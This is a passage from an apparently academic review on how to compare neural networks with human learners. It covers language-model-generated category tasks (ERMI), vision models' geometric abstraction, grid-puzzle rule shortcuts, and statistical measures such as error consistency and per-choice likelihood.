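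This is the most informative of Ellis's tests, but it is small, with about eight participants per concept, mostly from his own academic department. Both concepts are also easy to put into words, which favours a model that generates rules in English. Concepts that are easy for people to learn but hard to describe, or the reverse, would be a harder test.

### Realistic tasks from a language model

Text can also supply human-like expectations even when the final model contains no sentences. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 2, to invent problems like those people meet in everyday life. They meta-trained a network on these problems and compared its choices with people's.

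Claude first named some features and two categories, such as sodium, fat and protein for healthy and unhealthy food. It then listed made-up foods, each with a number for every feature and a category label. Jagadish and colleagues generated roughly 10,000 such tasks for each number of features (three, four or six).

They removed all the words before training. The network, a small transformer, saw only rescaled numbers and a label of 0 or 1, which they assigned to the two categories at random. It learned to predict each label from the items and labels before it:

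$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_{1:t},\, y_{1:t-1})\Big].$$

As in the tile game, the weights stay fixed at test time. But the model is trained on correct labels instead of rewards, and the human information comes from the choice of tasks. Jagadish and colleagues call the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

To check that the generated tasks were realistic, the researchers compared them with 28 real data sets. A simple classifier's accuracy levelled off at about 75% on both, but reached nearly 100% on synthetic tasks with a straight boundary between the categories. The generated tasks scored 0.38 on a measure of how unequally the features matter, about halfway between the synthetic tasks (0.32) and the real ones (0.45). However, the real data sets come from a machine-learning benchmark, so they may not represent what people encounter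 in daily life.

### Fits to people's category choices

In a classic 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard and colleagues, people sorted eight objects that differed in shape, size and color. The six versions of the task ranged from a rule about one feature to a division that people had to memorize object by object. ERMI found the one-feature rule easiest and the memorized division hardest, as people do. Its error rates were much closer to people's than those of a network of the same design trained on the synthetic straight-boundary tasks (mean squared error 0.03, compared with 0.26).

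Jagadish and colleagues then fitted eight models to the individual choices of 96 adults in a partial replication with four of the six versions. ERMI needed only one setting per person, which controls how random the choices are. They estimated the share of participants for whom each model gave the best explanation:

| Model | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| ERMI | 43% |
| Rational model of categorization | 41% |
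| Same network, straight-boundary tasks | 10% |
| Same network, curved-boundary tasks | 5% |

ERMI and the rational model are practically tied, given a margin of about five points on both figures. The rational model is a theory that the psychologist John Anderson published in 1991, and Jagadish and colleagues trained a network on tasks generated from it. They took the theory's settings from an earlier study and did not count them as fitted parameters, which gave the rational model a slight advantage. Still, it did about as well as ERMI, which was trained on thousands of tasks generated by a language model. Those tasks were therefore not necessary for a good fit in this experiment.

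These shares rank the models but don't measure how well the best one predicts. If ERMI's reported fit covers all the participants, who made at most 36,864 choices in total, ERMI gave their actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of at most about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining error must be noise that no model could predict.

When Claude took part in the same experiment, it learned faster than people did and had difficulty with different versions of the task than they did. It fit people's choices less well than ERMI, but by the same estimate the difference is only about one percentage point in the average probability assigned to those choices. Claude was also at a disadvantage because the researchers could record only its answers, not its confidence in them.

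In a second experiment, with 60 people and 14 made-up words, ERMI best explained an estimated 32% of participants. A standard model based on remembered examples came second, with 24%. In a third experiment, ERMI generalised to most new objects as people did, but it did so after two blocks of training, while people needed 16 or more. ERMI's prior may resemble people's, but ERMI learns from examples much more efficiently.

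### Curves and choices

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, extended the method to two other kinds of learning. (The category results are largely those of 2024, so they are not an independent confirmation.)

In one experiment, 177 people looked at scatter plots and drew the curve they thought lay behind the points. The researchers had Claude generate about 10,000 relationships between everyday quantities, such as calorie intake and weight. About three quarters were straight lines, mostly rising. A network trained on these relationships predicted the drawn curves better than one trained on a prior that psychologists had written by hand. Its squared error was a third lower within the range of the points (0.0171 against 0.0256) and about half as large beyond it (0.0223 against 0.0424). The researchers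 did not fit anything to people's answers in this experiment. The hand-written prior also favoured rising lines, so the improvement must come from subtler differences between the two sets of training tasks.

In the other experiments, people repeatedly judged which of two options was better, based on two or four attributes. ERMI best explained the choices of an estimated 73% of participants with two attributes and 63% with four. The models it beat included a network trained on problems generated the same way as the experiment's, which should make nearly optimal choices. This makes sense if people bring expectations from elsewhere, since nobody had told them how the researchers generated the problems.

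In all three areas, networks trained on hand-designed tasks matched people less well than those trained on generated tasks. It is harder to tell which property of the generated tasks matters. For categories, the straight-boundary tasks differ from the generated ones in at least three ways: they are nearly free of noise, their features are uncorrelated, and a straight line always separates the categories. One test would be to add noise to the labels of the straight-boundary tasks and retrain the network. If its choices then resembled people's, much of the benefit of Claude's tasks would come from teaching the network that labels are unreliable.

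Jagadish and colleagues argue that no one could write a formula that matches every statistic of real tasks, including those nobody has measured. But a language model does not guarantee this match either. When they used GPT-4 to generate tasks in 2024, it mostly drew feature values uniformly at random and applied simple rules, so the tasks resembled the synthetic ones. They also found that the generated data centred on the United States and the West. The network's prior therefore depends on which language model generates the tasks and whose text that model was trained on.

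### Descriptions, judgements and ordinary text

The tile-game agents, Ellis's model and ERMI obtain their human information in different ways.

| Source | What people provided | What researchers fitted to human responses |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of tasks (tile game) | Sentences about the training boards | Nothing |
| Direct judgements (Ellis's tuned prior) | Answers to the questions the model must answer | About 400 parameters |
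| Text from pretraining (ERMI) | Writing produced for other purposes | At most one setting per participant in the network itself |

The sources overlap, since the tile-game descriptions passed through a pretrained encoder and Ellis's model relies on pretrained language models at every step.

Judgements are the most direct source because they record the behaviour the model should reproduce. A researcher who wants to model how people answer one kind of question should probably collect answers to that kind of question. But a model trained on those answers is expected to agree with similar ones, so only new concepts or new kinds of task can show that it has learned something general. Descriptions are less direct. The people who wrote them never played the game, so it was more surprising that an agent trained on them did better on the boards people find easy. The result was also much coarser,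 because it concerned average scores on two sets of boards rather than single choices.

This problem may also affect a model that relies on ordinary text. Nobody fits its prior to the experiment, but language models may have read about the experiments. The number game appears in textbooks, and Shepard's categories are among the best-known materials in the field. Jagadish and colleagues also began their prompts by saying they were psychologists planning a category-learning experiment, which could have led Claude to imitate published experiments as well as everyday life. Replacing that opening with a request for ordinary records, such as a shop's price list, would test whether it had this effect. For Ellis's model, the two new color concepts already provide a partial check, since the language models cannot have read how his 16 participants would answer.

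## Pretrained models with and without language, compared with people on abstraction tasks

The tile-game agents were small, and every description they learned from was about tiles. Large image models allow a broader comparison, because some learn from pictures alone and others from pictures with captions. If language in general conveys people's abstractions, the models that learned from captions should make choices more like people's.

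### Two hundred networks and three matching tasks

In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Wenjie, Henderson and colleagues (2025) gave the same visual tasks to over 200 pretrained networks, to macaques, to adults and children in the United States, and to adults of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon.

All three tasks use a match-to-sample format. *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys* (Li, Boni and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, describes a version in which the participant touches a sample picture, waits about half a second, and then touches whichever of two new pictures matches it. A network can do such a trial without extra training. A program uses the network to compute an embedding for each of the three pictures, then picks the choice whose embedding is closer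 to the sample's.

The tasks become steadily more abstract. (The examples here are illustrations, not trials from the study.)

- **Visual-semantic similarity:** the sample is a dog, and the choices are a wolf and a sofa.
- **Shape regularity:** the sample is a square, and the choices are a tilted square and a four-sided shape with one corner out of place.
- **Relational reasoning:** the sample is two identical circles, and the choices are two identical squares, or a circle and a triangle.

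A network that compares overall appearance will probably get the relational example wrong, because the circle and triangle share a circle with the sample, while the two squares share only the relation "same" with it.

As the tasks became more abstract, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices moved further from those of human adults. But the networks and all the human groups still shared some internal structure, in that they tended to treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. A network may therefore encode much of what people see and still make different choices.

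Wenjie and colleagues list language supervision among the design choices that affect how well a model matches people, along with architecture, scale and training regime, but their published account, a one-page abstract, gives no effect size. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), another abstract of the study, links language supervision and varied training data to how transformers understand regular shapes. The sentence making this link is missing a verb, so reading it to mean that they help is a guess.

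The comparison with monkeys also needs care, because monkeys have some sensitivity to abstract geometry. Li and colleagues estimated how much each group relied on geometric properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, rather than general visual similarity. In their match-to-sample task, the weight of these properties was 0.50 for monkeys, 0.51 for Tsimane' adults and 0.89 for preschoolers. In an odd-one-out task, it was 0.62 for monkeys and 1.06 for human adults. Some sensitivity to geometric rules evidently doesn't require language, although Li and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from recognising a shape when it is rotated.

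### Geometry without captions

Most of these comparisons include CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, by matching altered versions of the same picture and filling in hidden patches.

*Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared people with CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, an older and smaller classifier. In one test, the task is to find the shape with a displaced corner among six four-sided shapes. People do this more accurately when the other shapes are squares than when they are irregular. CLIP and DINOv2 showed the same pattern over about 60,000 trials. ResNet-50 did not, and its errors were closer to those of baboons.

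In another task, people memorised a drawing and then picked it out from six. The distances between a network's embeddings predicted how long people took to choose at least as well as the length of the shortest program for the drawing did. The $R^2$ values were similar (0.93 for DINOv2, 0.91 for CLIP, 0.89 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for program length), and all the fits included the same background variables, so these values barely distinguish the models. Program length predicted how long people spent memorising the drawing better than the embedding distances did.

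The hardest task was learning a geometric category from a few examples, where only the arrangement of the parts distinguished members from non-members. CLIP was right 70% of the time, DINOv2 66% and ResNet-50 64%, compared with 91% for people.

Except on that last task, DINOv2 generally reproduced human behaviour better than CLIP. Campbell and colleagues suggest that training on language may not help a network form geometric abstractions.

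In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) found a stronger pattern in the same direction. Their test covers 43 concepts, such as parallel lines and symmetry. Each item has five pictures that fit the concept and one that does not. The table shows seven of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Captions | Parameters | Training pictures | Correct |
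|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | No | 86 million | 142 million | 48.9% |
| ViT | No | 86 million | 14 million | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 11 million | 1.3 million | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 26 million | 1.3 million | 37.8% |
| CLIP (transformer) | Yes | 150 million | 400 million | 37.8% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Yes | 90 million | 400 million | 33.3% |
| ALIGN | Yes | 174 million | 700 million | 24.4% |

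Children aged three to six scored 37.7% and Western adults 85.1%. The two image-only transformers also came closest to people in which classes of concept were easy or hard. Their scores by class correlated above 0.9 with the young children's, but across only seven classes.

Such comparisons are weaker evidence than co-training with controls. In the tile game, the agents that learned from human descriptions and those that learned from synthetic ones had the same design, settings and training boards. Here, as the table shows, the models trained with captions also differ from the others in size, training task, and the number and kind of pictures they learned from. ViT and the ResNets are not entirely free of language either, because they learned from category labels that people had assigned.

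The test is also so small that DINOv2's lead over the better version of CLIP amounts to about five items. Even if DINOv2 solved everything CLIP solved and five more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

These problems weaken the claim that captions do harm, but a single image-only network with the human preference for regular shapes is still enough to show that the preference doesn't require captions. *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks* (2023) reports that building a constraint on relations into a network's design can also produce this preference.

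### Comparisons that hold more fixed

The results look different when the task concerns what things are instead of how their parts are arranged. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared 86 pretrained models with people learning categories and numerical relationships from natural images. Training set size mattered a great deal, but the models that best predicted people's choices had also often been trained on text and images together. In *Language modulates vision* (2025), a model trained with category labels matched human judgements better than one trained without labels, and CLIP matched them better still. *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on an experiment in which monkeys and people sorted pictures of objects, reports that the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved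 most like networks trained to align images with language.

Most of these models differ in more than whether they were trained on language. Lupyan (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, writes that the most direct test would systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on nonlinguistic data. A few studies come close to this for vision.

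*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained image-only models on the same web pictures used to train CLIP models. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), the image-only models match or beat CLIP at answering questions about pictures once they are large enough, and they are still improving at seven billion parameters, where CLIP has levelled off. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) describes a smaller comparison, with the same architecture and pictures throughout, in which captions did help a network represent fine-grained categories and written text. These results concern what models can do, as do the controlled experiments on language guidance by Gowda and colleagues, who did not show their test images to people.

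The closest study to a matched comparison with people uses brain activity instead of choices. In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 27 children and 20 adults looking at 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. They compared the recordings with CLIP and with SimCLR, an image-only model with the same design, training images and training time as CLIP. After they removed everything in CLIP's pattern of similarities that SimCLR could predict, what was left at one intermediate layer still matched the children's brain activity.

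Bersch and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and do not attribute the difference to language, because CLIP and SimCLR also differ in their training objectives. To test the role of language, one could keep CLIP's objective and change only the text, for instance by pairing each photograph with its camera settings instead of its caption.

Captions seem to help with objects but not with geometry, yet descriptions helped with a geometric task in the tile game. The difference may come from what the text describes. A web caption may mention a dog and a beach, but it rarely mentions that two edges are parallel. People who described the tile boards wrote about lines, corners and shapes because the boards contained little else. All these results make sense if text mainly passes on the distinctions it mentions. Researchers could test this directly by training matched networks on geometric figures,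 one with captions that describe the geometry and one without captions.

### Patterns passed on as pictures and as words

Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, studied how describing a pattern in words changes it as people pass it on. Their method resembles the game of telephone. In the picture chains, each person studied a seven-by-seven board of red and white tiles for five seconds, then reproduced it from memory for the next person. In the word chains, one person described the board, another drew a board from the description, and so on. The study had 348 participants. Each condition had 100 chains of ten boards, and both conditions started from the same random boards.

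As in Gibbs Sampling with People, the boards should come to reflect people's prior, here because people fill gaps in their memory with what they expect. A word chain brings in two priors, one for interpreting pictures and one for interpreting descriptions:

$$\text{board} \to \text{idea} \to \text{words} \to \text{idea} \to \text{board}.$$

If the two priors are the same, putting the boards into words does not change which boards are common in the long run. Suppose instead that people expect stripes 30% of the time when they recall a picture and 60% when they read a description. If the messages were so vague that people had to rely on their expectations alone, the picture chains would produce stripes 30% of the time and the word chains 60%. With clearer messages, the word chains would produce stripes between 30% and 60% of the time.

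People's word chains often arrived at checkerboards, squares and stripes, while their picture chains tended toward patterns that are harder to name. The boards in the word chains were also simpler on all three of the study's measures: an estimate of the shortest program that produces the board, the balance of red and white, and how well a tile's color predicts the colors of its neighbors.

Kumar and colleagues ran the same chains with GPT-4 and found that words made less difference to its boards than to people's. This interaction was significant on every measure, but only barely for program length (p = 0.044). They conclude that GPT-4 relies on language-like representations even when it works from pictures, and that people's visual and verbal expectations are easier to separate.

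The conclusion about GPT-4 is shaky because even the picture condition involved text. GPT-4 saw an image of the board but had to type its answer as a matrix of ones and zeros. It could still see the image while answering, so the task tested how accurately it read a grid rather than what it filled in from memory.

The human result has a simpler problem, which is that each new board in a word chain takes two people, one to describe and one to draw, while a picture chain takes only one. The pattern therefore has twice as many chances to change, and word chains did move faster from board to board. Suppose each person removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the chain's random starting board and the kind of board people expect. After ten boards, a picture chain would keep $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the difference and a word chain $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$, even if the priors were identical.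 Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains would be a useful check. Another would be to compare ten boards of a word chain with twenty of a picture chain.

If the difference between the priors is real, a description favours patterns that have names and so doesn't neutrally reflect what people expect to see. That would fit the result for the agent trained on brief descriptions, which showed an even stronger bias towards people's patterns than people did.

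### Solving grid puzzles, and how

The small tile-game agents learned statistical patterns where people seemed to use rules, but their failures are weak evidence about today's systems, which solve much harder grid puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of its hidden puzzles, and soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on a similar set (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

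A high score doesn't show how a system found the answer. Beger and colleagues studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked three models to produce the answer grid and state the rule they had found. When given the grids as numbers, at medium effort and without tools, o3 got 77.1% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 60.2%. People, who saw colored pictures, got 73.0%.

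The models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the numerical code of their color, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude got the right answer by finding the least frequent colors and choosing the one with the second-smallest code.

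A person looking at colored tiles could not have used either rule, because the number codes for the colors appear only in the text version. Renumbering the colors could change Claude's answer, but people would still see the same puzzle.

With pictures as input, accuracy without tools fell to about 5%, yet many of the stated rules were the intended ones. The models had often recognised the concept but could not produce the correct grid. In both versions, the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules are reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may rely less on such shortcuts.

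In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model either understood a rule completely or not at all, an average of 63.5% would mean that it got all ten grids right on 63.5% of the puzzles. If its successes were independent of the puzzle, it would get all ten right on only $0.635^{10} \approx 1\%$ of them. The actual share lies between the two, which suggests that the models often have a rule that works for some grids and not for others. Careless errors could also contribute, since a solver that knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right on only 60% of the puzzles.

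Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles clustered in the models' internal representations more by the operation they require, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, than by the concept behind them. A human annotator choosing from a list of the 16 concepts identified the intended one for 96.75% of the puzzles, but people might also group the puzzles by operation if nobody told them what to look for.

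## What it takes to show that an agent matches human choices

A model can solve a grid puzzle with a rule no person would use, so equal scores do not show that a model and a person solve puzzles the same way. In the tile game, calling an agent "human-like" could mean any of four things, each more demanding than the last.

| Claim | What a researcher has to compare | In the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
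| People and the agent find the same set of boards easier | Scores on one set with scores on the other | Tested |
| They play equally well | People's and the agent's scores on each set | Plotted side by side, without a test of the match |
| They make errors in the same places | Errors on each board or in each position | Not tested |
| They choose each tile with the same probability | Choices in each position | Not tested |

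An agent that matched people's probabilities after every possible sequence of moves would also satisfy the other three claims, because its games would unfold as people's do. But an agent can satisfy the weaker claims without satisfying the stronger ones. Kumar and colleagues mostly relied on the weakest claim, writing that learners that do better on boards sampled from people's prior "can be said to have a human-like inductive bias".

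### Three players with the same gap

Suppose that people and two agents get these scores, where lower is better:

| Player | GSP boards | Control boards | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Agent A | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

All three have the same gap, but agent B plays far better than people on both sets. Only agent A matches their level.

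Even agent A may play quite differently from people. Suppose the GSP set contains just two boards, a line and a ring, and the nearest-neighbour heuristic uncovers 4 white tiles on each, with a standard deviation of 2.5. People uncover 1 white tile on the line and 4 on the ring, so they score −1.2 and 0, or −0.6 on average. Agent A gets the same average, but it uncovers 4 on the line, which people find easy, and 1 on the ring.

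Comparing scores board by board would expose this, but two players can also uncover the same number of white tiles on a board without choosing any of the same ones. To test whether the agent makes the same choices as people, a researcher has to put them in the same position and compare their next moves. Kumar and colleagues did this informally in 2023 by showing a half-finished board to ten people per rule. With more boards and people, the same design would support two stronger measures.

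### Agreement on errors

Suppose that a person and an agent each choose the next tile on 100 half-finished boards, and each finds a red tile on 70 of them. They will agree fairly often by chance. Error consistency, a measure that *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

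Here $p_o$ is the share of boards on which both players are right or both are wrong. $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors are independent, where one player is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$. With $a = b = 0.7$, chance agreement is $0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58$. If the two players agree on 85% of boards, $\kappa$ is $0.27/0.42 \approx 0.64$. If they agree on 58%, $\kappa$ is zero.

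*Beyond accuracy* explains why the measure is named after errors although it also counts correct answers. When two players are right most of the time, their shared successes provide little evidence about how they work, and the few trials with errors are the most informative.

A positive $\kappa$ can arise just because some boards are hard for everyone. Suppose both players are right 95% of the time on half of the boards and 45% of the time on the rest, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. They will agree on about 70.5% of the boards, so $\kappa$ is about 0.3. A useful baseline would therefore be the agreement between people and the nearest-neighbour heuristic, which doesn't take lines or rings into account.

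The maximum possible $\kappa$ is also lower when one player is right more often than the other. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, they must disagree on at least 20 boards out of 100, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.41. This limit would apply to an agent that beats people on GSP boards, as the one trained on brief descriptions did, even if people made every error that it made.

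Finally, $\kappa$ counts two errors as agreement even if the players chose different white tiles. On half-finished boards, a researcher can also count how often the players chose the same tile.

For image classifiers, *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people, and concludes that their behaviour still differs considerably. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) repeatedly resampled the data from an earlier comparison and recalculated the results. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, but each model's confidence interval overlapped its neighbours'. Rankings of models by this measure therefore need care, because differences that looked meaningful were often too small to establish with the available data.

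### The probability of each choice

A trained agent does more than pick a tile. Its policy gives every tile a probability, so a researcher can ask how probable the agent considered the moves that people actually made:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

$a_i$ is the tile that person $i$ chose, $s_i$ is the position and the moves that led to it, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The average log-likelihood $\ell$ is easier to interpret as $e^\ell$, the geometric mean of the probabilities that $\pi$ assigns to people's choices.

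In this invented example, a half-finished board has eight covered tiles. Seven of ten people choose tile X, two choose Y and one chooses Z. The last column is $e^\ell$.

| Source of the probabilities | X | Y | Z | Each other tile | Average probability of people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own shares | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| Agent C | 60% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| Agent D | 10% | 70% | 10% | 2% | 15% |
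| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If X and Y are the only red tiles left, both agents find a red tile 80% of the time, so counting errors would not distinguish them. The likelihood does distinguish them, because agent D rarely makes the move that most people make.

Whether that difference matters depends on the board. If X and Y are the two ends of the same line, people and agent D may both have recognised the line but started at different ends. If X and Y belong to different shapes, people and the agent probably expect different patterns. The likelihood measure lowers the agent's score equally in both cases, so it helps to report it alongside agreement on errors, which ignores the order in which players uncover red tiles.

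Agents trained by reward also tend to be too confident to score well on this measure. An agent that gives X a probability of 99.9% and divides the rest equally among the other seven tiles nearly always makes people's favourite move. Yet its average is only 7%, worse than guessing, because it gives almost no probability to the tiles that three of the ten people chose. Training by reward doesn't encourage the agent to vary its choices as people do, because always taking the best tile earns at least as much as mixing. A researcher can make the probabilities less extreme with a temperature, as Ellis did in his model of concept learning. The temperature should be fitted on different boards from those used for the test.

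The comparison could also use complete games. A program can replay a person's game to the agent one move at a time and record the probability the agent gives to each next click. The program has to replay the whole sequence because the output of the agent's LSTM depends on earlier moves and rewards as well as the visible tiles. Kumar and colleagues have published the behavioural data from the eight-rule study. If the data include every click, this comparison would need no new participants.

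### How well people predict one another

Because people disagree, no single set of probabilities could score above 45% on the ten choices in the example, so a score of 40% is better than it may look. The underlying theorem is that, on average, no probabilities give a higher log-likelihood than the correct ones. Binz and colleagues cite it to explain why meta-training leads to Bayesian predictions.

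But 45% is too high a ceiling, because it uses each person's choice to predict that same choice. A fairer method predicts each person's choice from those of the other nine. Only one person chose Z, so the other nine choices would give that choice a probability of zero. One remedy is to add half a choice to the count for each of the eight covered tiles. The predicted probabilities are then 6.5/13 for each person who chose X, 1.5/13 for each who chose Y and 0.5/13 for the one who chose Z, and their geometric mean across the ten people is 29%.

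Agent C easily beats that figure, but the figure is low because ten people are too few for a good estimate. With 100 people who chose in the same proportions, the same method gives 43%, close to the upper limit of 45%. Agent C's result therefore doesn't show that it understands people better than they understand one another. An experiment on half-finished boards would need far more than ten people per board to measure how close an agent comes to the upper limit.

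The ceiling for error consistency is the average $\kappa$ between pairs of people. Both ceilings require different people to judge the same positions. Showing everyone the same half-finished boards guarantees this, but people playing complete games may reach different positions.

### Unequal experience

The agents trained for a million episodes on fewer than 500 boards, an average of more than 2,000 episodes per board, while people had no training. Whether this is unfair depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

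*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that the total data a person can learn from is limited, and that meta-learning tunes a learner's inductive bias over many small datasets. On this view, the agent's million episodes stand in for whatever shaped people's expectations before the experiment, and the comparison starts with the first move on a new board. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the difference in training, and explain in their earlier studies that they assumed people already had useful biases from experience.

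That is a reasonable basis for comparing what players expect of a new board. It says little about how efficiently they acquired those expectations.

Each person also played only one kind of board, so the human gap is a difference between two groups of 50 and can't be calculated for any individual. If the average gap is 0.4, an agent with a gap of 0.7 would be within the normal human range if individual gaps typically vary by 0.3, but far outside it if they vary by 0.05. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, but a version in which everyone played a mix of both kinds could. Mixing the boards would also make it harder for people to adapt to one kind during the session.

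The agents' error bars, for their part, leave out the variation between boards. For a conclusion about GSP or control boards in general, the standard error of an average score should be roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{agents}}^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{boards}}^2}{B}},$$

where $A$ is the number of trained agents and $B$ the number of boards. Suppose that scores vary by 0.1 between agents and by 0.5 between boards. With 15 agents and 25 boards, the two parts contribute 0.026 and 0.1, so an error bar based on agents alone would be about a quarter of the right length. Training 1,000 more agents would hardly help, but testing on 100 more boards would.

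Comparing two agents on the same boards removes much of this error, but comparing GSP boards with control boards does not.

### Children and networks on the same categories

An experiment with children shows how much can depend on the test conditions. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network, which they trained 20 times from different random starting points. They wanted what the psychologist Chaz Firestone calls a "species-fair" comparison, which can involve giving machines human limitations, giving people machine-like ones, or adapting the task to suit each.

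The learners had to work out what made an object a member of one of six invented categories, such as "modi". The defining feature was size, shape or surface pattern. Children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. For one, three or all six pairs, the experimenter said which objects belonged. For the others, she only said "Look at these!"

Qiu and Leong also varied alignment, their term for how easy the pairs were to compare. With high alignment, a member and a non-member differed only in the defining feature, while two members shared that feature but had different colors. With low alignment, members and non-members differed in other ways too, and two members also had the same color, which could be mistaken for the defining feature.

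Each cell gives the children's percentage correct, then the network's.

| Feature | Alignment | 1 labelled pair | 3 labelled pairs | 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | High | 69 / 91 | 88 / 90 | 100 / 90 |
| Size | Low | 56 / 100 | 62 / 100 | 48 / 100 |
| Shape | High | 100 / 53 | 96 / 69 | 96 / 80 |
| Shape | Low | 79 / 60 | 94 / 53 | 90 / 60 |
| Pattern | High | 100 / 68 | 94 / 87 | 100 / 90 |
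| Pattern | Low | 81 / 72 | 73 / 98 | 82 / 93 |

Averaged over all 18 conditions, the children scored 84% and the network 81%. These close averages are not enough to show that the network matches the children. The children did worst on size, while the network did worst on shape. Low alignment also lowered the children's average by about 20 percentage points but made almost no difference to the network's.

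Whether the network or the children did better depended on the condition, so testing only one could mislead. With size categories and high alignment, the network was ahead after one labelled pair, but the children were ahead after six. With low alignment, the network was far ahead throughout. More labels did not reliably improve the children's performance overall. They helped the network with shape categories, but only when alignment was high.

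The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Each child learned six categories, giving 144 results, or an average of eight for each of the 18 conditions. The six categories covered six combinations of feature and alignment, so each combination apparently used a single set of objects. The size category with low alignment may have been difficult partly because of its particular objects, just as a few odd boards could affect the tile-game results.

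Conditions also differed between the children and the network. Even for unlabelled pairs, the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, which the children did not. The network also trained on its pictures for 200 passes, while the children had years of experience with objects. Their scores were calculated differently too. The children's score is the share of the six category members that they identified, while the network's also counts correct rejections. If children could choose as many objects as they liked, a child who chose all 12 would score 100%, and a network that did the same would score 50%.

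Qiu and Leong conclude that a model should reproduce how people's performance changes across conditions, not just their average performance. The performance gap in the tile game is a simple measure of such change, with two conditions instead of 18.

### What the gap is good for

The gap's insensitivity to overall skill, which makes it inadequate as a measure of level, is useful for detecting a selective change. If better training lowers an agent's scores on GSP and control boards by the same amount $\delta$, then

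$$(z_{\text{control}} - \delta) - (z_{\text{GSP}} - \delta) = z_{\text{control}} - z_{\text{GSP}},$$

and the gap stays the same. In their 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues described the difference between people's and agents' strategies as "orthogonal to overall performance". A new first layer had made their agent much better at the game without changing which boards it found easier.

The agents that predicted tile colors and those that predicted people's descriptions both improved on the baseline's GSP scores, so raw accuracy alone can't separate these effects.

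But skill cancels out only if it changes both scores equally. Suppose a player can see through the covers and never uncovers a white tile. If the heuristic averages 4 white tiles on GSP boards, with a standard deviation of 2, this player scores −2 on them. If it averages 3 on control boards, with the same standard deviation, the player scores −1.5. The gap is +0.5, although the player has no expectations about patterns. As agents approach perfect play, their gaps will increasingly depend on the boards and the heuristic.

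A researcher can check for this by calculating a perfect player's gap on the test boards, which requires no further experiments. Perfect play cannot explain the results of the agent trained on people's descriptions, because that agent's scores on the control boards got worse.
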